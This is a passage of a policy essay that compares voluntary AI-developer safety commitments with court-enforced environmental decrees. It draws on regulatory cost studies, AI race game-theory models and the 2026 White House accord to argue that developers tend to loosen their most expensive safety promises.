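Under rules like these, Larch could not lower the standard because the government would set it. Larch would also lose its best excuse for doing less, since its rivals would face the same rules. The government could still relax the rules, as the EU did for carmakers in 2025, but only publicly and for every company. These rules are not law yet, but in Segerson and Miceli's model of regulatory threats, companies do more voluntarily as such a law becomes more likely.

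### A framework compared with a court decree

The table sets these arrangements beside the sewer decrees.

| Arrangement | May the company lower the standard alone? | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | Yes | Follow its own internal procedure |
| SB 53 | Yes | Publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | Record its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office |
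| Paris Call | Yes | Nothing specific |
| Consent decree | No | Persuade a judge, and usually the regulator as well |

If Akron had been subject to a law like SB 53 instead of a decree, it could have weakened its own target. When the estimate for its last treatment plant reached $209 million, the city could have changed "zero untreated overflows" to "three a year", posted an explanation and still complied fully with the law. It would not have had to convince Judge Adams, who asked how much of the increase was ordinary inflation.

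Legislators had reasons for choosing the looser arrangement. The AEI report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Improving safeguards through a court would also be slow. Akron needed a judge's approval for all three of its sensible substitutions, while Anthropic published four new versions of its policy in the five months after its February rewrite. A company that could never weaken a promise would also promise very little. Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests that companies already think this way, even when the penalty is only $1 million.

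A law could let companies raise a standard or set a stricter threshold freely, but require them to get an outside body's consent before lowering one, or at least to announce the change before releasing the model. Replacing one safeguard with another would be harder to regulate. Someone would have to judge whether Larch's retrained model protects people as well as 100-hour filters do, and California does not yet have enough independent evaluators to do that for every developer.

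## Does the environmental record tell us anything about AI companies?

Most of the new AI laws let a developer lower its own safety standard as long as it announces the change, so a lot depends on whether developers will want to. The environmental cases suggest that they will, by an argument with five steps:

1. Keeping AI safety promises will become more expensive.
2. Organisations that face unexpectedly high costs ask for relief.
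3. The relief they get depends on who decides. Judges and regulators mostly allowed more time or a new method, while companies that answered to nobody often lowered the standard or dropped it.
4. AI developers decide for themselves.
5. AI developers will therefore lower or withdraw their most expensive promises.

The opening claim is wrong as written because many safeguards get cheaper. The rest is fairly sound, but it supports a tendency rather than a forecast, and it applies best to promises that take a company time to keep.

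### Safeguards often get cheaper

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts of the cost of 28 environmental and workplace rules, most of them American, with later studies of what the rules did cost. The forecast of total cost was more than 25% above the later figure for 14 rules and more than 25% below it for only three.

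Their 1999 working paper describes a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle. Officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found ways round the problem and destroyed three. In another of the paper's examples, carmakers had to stop using a coolant that damages the ozone layer. From 1991, most new American car air conditioners used a substitute that nobody had known how to make commercially in 1986.

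But some of the apparent savings came from doing less. Industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule to protect coke-oven workers, mainly because plants did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that American regulators had underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they had overestimated it.

Simpson (2011) points out in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that cost forecasts can be right on average even when most of them are too high. Suppose regulators expect ten rules to cost $100 million each. If eight cost $75 million and two run into trouble and cost $200 million, the average is still $100 million. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes and could not show any bias, though that is a small sample. He thinks the bigger problem is that the forecasts are inaccurate.

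A safeguard will not necessarily cost more than its maker planned. Hanford and Akron are misleading examples because both are public works. Harrington and colleagues note that publicly funded cleanups and sewage plants are more likely than other programmes to exceed their cost forecasts. One explanation they cite is that planners choose the designs that look cheapest, and so tend to pick the ones whose costs they have underestimated.

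Anthropic reports a large fall in the cost of running its misuse classifiers. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model, and its successor adds about 1%. A developer that spends $100 million a year on running its model would pay $23.7 million a year for the old classifiers and about $1 million for the new ones. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is consistent with this, reporting that the new system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the old one.

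The saving came from screening every exchange with a probe that reads the model's internal calculations and takes very little compute, then sending only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more. Protection did not get worse, at least in Anthropic's own tests. Hired attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and found one serious vulnerability. The new system also refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the old one.

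But attackers and models improve too. In November 2026 Anthropic was again holding back releases until it had better filters, so keeping the whole promise does not necessarily get cheaper when one set of filters does.

The regulatory studies also leave out delay, which matters most to an AI developer. They compare direct spending on equipment and operations, and Harrington and colleagues point out that official forecasts usually ignore disrupted production and delayed innovation. A safeguard that is cheap to run can still hold up a launch for months. The argument should therefore start from the narrower claim that keeping some promises will take a developer more time than it expected. Outsiders should still want evidence when a developer says this has happened, since the diesel makers could not prove that their costs had risen as much as they claimed.

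Falling costs could also make promises stronger. Farber's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* suggests adding an automatic ratchet to rules, so that requirements get tougher if compliance is cheaper than expected. Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, could promise to raise its filter test from 100 hours to 150 if the filters use less than 2% of its computing budget. Developers have been much keener on escape clauses. The nearest thing to a ratchet in their frameworks is probably Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it can afford to.

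### The agreements that nobody reopened

We know about Akron and Caterpillar because they went to court. Many other cities and companies must have paid more than they expected and said nothing, and a study of renegotiated deals will miss them. This weakens the claim that organisations with higher costs ask for relief.

A few of the sources count every promise, including those no one tried to renegotiate. By the end of 2001, the Energy Department had requested about one milestone change for every five milestones in its nuclear cleanup agreements, and most companies with climate targets for 2020 reported meeting them. So most of these promises did not need to be loosened, though many were probably easy to keep.

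None of the studies reports what share of the organisations whose costs had really risen asked for relief. The share cannot be 100%, because the Energy Department paid extra to meet its deadline in Idaho, though the state had unusual leverage.

The court records miss failures as well as successes, such as the climate targets that quietly vanished from company reports.

### Akron did not volunteer

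Akron promised zero sewer overflows only after the federal government sued it, whereas Anthropic pledged to pause when no law required it to. One might conclude that the two cases are unrelated.

The argument is that promises fare worse when no outsider can refuse a change, and it relies on the contrast with the decrees, where an outsider could. Safety frameworks are much more like the chemical industry's code, the carmakers' 140-gram CO2 target, the climate targets and BP's pledge to cut production, and most of those promises gave way.

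A harder problem is that outside judgment and legal force nearly always occurred together. We cannot tell how much of Akron's loss was due to Judge Adams's independence and how much to his power to impose penalties. An outside decision-maker is not enough alone, since the Energy Department's regulators approved nearly all of its requests to change a milestone.

Breaking a voluntary promise also has consequences for a company. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who reported experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, listed some of them. The company faces legal risks for misleading customers and shareholders, it looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and the teams and procedures it built are hard to dismantle. These are real deterrents, but most are weaker when a company publicly rewrites the promise and gives its reasons.

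A company that writes its own promise can choose one it expects to keep. Voluntary promises should therefore last longer than decrees but require less, and the vague commitments companies made to the White House fit this pattern well. Anthropic's first policy was unusual because it required a lot.

### A game in which promises have penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used a mathematical model of an AI race to study whether a voluntary promise could hold if breaking it led to a penalty.

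Two companies race through many rounds of development. In each round, a company either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they split it if they tie. A company that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The model treats a prize won 1.5 times as fast as worth 1.5 times as much. If we ignore the smaller running costs and profits, Larch can expect these gains:

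| Larch's choice | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Skips them | 60 | 30 |

Larch and its rival each do better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50.

This conflict arises only at middling levels of risk, here a 33% to 78% chance of disaster. The lower limit is 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of a company that skips precautions relative to a careful one. Above that limit, two careful companies do better than two careless ones. Below it, skipping precautions is better for society too in the model, because the benefits arrive sooner. The upper limit is 1 − 1/(3*s*), above which careful companies win out without any help.

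Han and colleagues then let the companies promise each other, before the race, to take precautions. The promise binds only if both make it. If a company breaks it, either the other company or an outside institution punishes it by reducing its speed, from 1.5 to 0.5 in their main example. A company that refuses to promise can skip precautions without punishment. The model follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best.

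In the lower part of the middle range, the strategy that took over was to make the promise, keep it and punish cheats. Companies that use this strategy take precautions only with a partner who has also promised, so, as the table shows, a company that refuses gets 30 when it could have had 60. Two companies that promise get 50 each. At low risk, companies that openly refused to promise did best, which was also the best result for society in the model. Punishing every risk-taker, whether or not it had promised, would have held back useful innovation.

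The model's result depends on the punishment. When punishing a cheater slowed the punisher just as much, some simulated companies promised and then cheated. According to the abstract of the 2022 journal version, such binding, punishable commitments are closer to law than to ordinary voluntary codes. The model is therefore good evidence that companies might make enforceable promises, but it is no evidence that unenforceable ones will last.

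It also leaves out several things that mattered in the real cases:

- A company in the model can break its promise but cannot rewrite it, and rewriting is what AI developers have mostly done.
- Everybody can see whether a company took precautions. Outsiders can rarely see how well a developer protects its model weights.
- A disaster hurts only the company that took the risk, and the public and the rival lose nothing.
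- There are only two companies, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more.
- A company sticks to one strategy throughout and does not react to falling behind.

Han later helped to test the last of these with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put more than 300 participants into pairs and let them choose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but players were about equally reckless at 60% and at 90%. The opponent's last move mattered more. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move next nearly doubled. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who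 were ahead.

These last findings came from analyses that the researchers added after their planned tests had failed, and volunteers in a game may behave differently from company boards. Still, the findings are what we would expect if developers give up precautions because a rival has pulled ahead, however dangerous they think the technology is.

### No one races a city to build a sewer

Akron had no competitor that could gain from its caution, whereas AI developers constantly worry that theirs will. This difference makes the record a less useful guide to how hard promises are to keep, but it supports the argument's conclusion. If cities with no rivals tried to escape expensive promises, companies in a close race should try harder to escape theirs. The diesel engine makers did have rivals, and two of the five asked for more time.

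Gan (2026) quantifies this pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three companies race to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger by enough. If a rule bound all three, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough, because it would offset the loss from receiving the profits a month later.

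A company acting alone needs a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times the 0.25 points needed otherwise. It bears only a third of the danger its speed creates, which triples the required cut from 0.25 to 0.75 points. Delay also improves its rivals' chances of winning the market, which adds about 7.5 points.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all companies go at full speed. A rule that slowed everyone would cut this to 6%. If one company slowed just as much on its own, its rivals would slow only partly and the chance would fall to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule achieves. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up.

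These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's scenario and chose the strength of competition that would make the companies put half their computing power into research. He did not measure how much companies care about being first, so the model cannot show that competition is this strong.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a company that moves first. In their model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Rivals in Gan's model also slow down when one company holds back a lot, so the two models differ mostly in degree. But the commitment has to be convincing, and a company that can rewrite its promise next month gives its rivals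 little reason to believe it.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead companies to hold back a product and learn from a rival's early mistakes instead of racing. A developer in that position would lose little by promising to wait. But in sources from Amodei's essays to the employees' letter, developers themselves say they lose a lot by waiting.

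### Who can say no to an AI developer?

Developers do mostly decide for themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance, concludes that developers revise their commitments unilaterally and have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions. The European Commission is a partial exception, since it can object to a weak safeguard regardless of what the developer's framework contains.

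The US government had a chance to change this on 29 September 2026, when the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

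The outside auditor is an improvement because someone without a stake in the launch would know that Larch's filters had lasted 20 hours, not 100. But the auditor cannot stop the launch, and Gan notes that the companies need not publish the results. The accord also sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, even if every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the companies would race faster once the danger was lower.

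### When a rewrite is a lesson

AI risk is a young science, so companies have good reason to revise their safety policies as they learn more. Some of Anthropic's changes seem to be revisions of this kind. For example, it dropped its three-month testing interval because the short interval had made staff rush. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that such flexibility may be appropriate if a framework is meant to guide a company's own experiments. Flexibility is much less appropriate if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to the framework, and the study found that some developers had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

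Suppose testers find every weakness in the first 20 hours of Larch's 100-hour test. Larch then has a good reason to cut the test to 20 hours, and it can publish the results. If instead the testers break the filters in hour 30 and Larch cuts the test to 20, it has learned only that it would fail the longer test. Both changes would look the same in the published framework, so the evidence behind a change matters more than the company's explanation.

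If a company revises its promises because it has learned something, some of them should become stricter. Anthropic did strengthen its policy in places, for example by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. But it has mostly loosened the requirements it must meet before proceeding with a dangerous model. The adviser who defended the 2026 rewrite argued that the old goals were distorting the company's safety work. That may be true, but it is more an argument about cost and priorities than a discovery about risk.

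Environmental regulators are not a good example of learning from experience either. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reports that every US administration since President Carter's has told agencies to reassess old rules, but the reviews rarely estimate a rule's actual costs and benefits.

### A late sewer and a stolen model

The last objection is the most serious, and it limits how reassuring the better environmental cases should be. In those cases deadlines slipped but standards survived, which was often tolerable. If Akron's plant opens three years late, about 300 million extra gallons of untreated sewage will reach the river, but the overflow will stop when the plant opens. Some environmental damage does last, such as the ground contamination from Hanford's leaking waste tanks.

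With AI, a single incident during the delay can defeat the purpose of the safeguard. Suppose Larch releases its model in July but needs another year to protect the weights properly, and the chance of theft in the meantime is 2% a month. Over the year, the chance of theft is more than one in five, and finishing the protection afterwards would not get the weights back.

Han and colleagues point to an older version of this problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People cannot predict what a new technology will do until it is widely used, and by then it may be too late to control it. A developer that waits for clear evidence before honouring an expensive promise may not get that evidence until a disaster happens.

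A regulator would therefore be too lenient if it copied the sewer courts and gave AI developers more time whenever they kept the same standard on paper. It would also have to require developers to hold the model back during the extra time.
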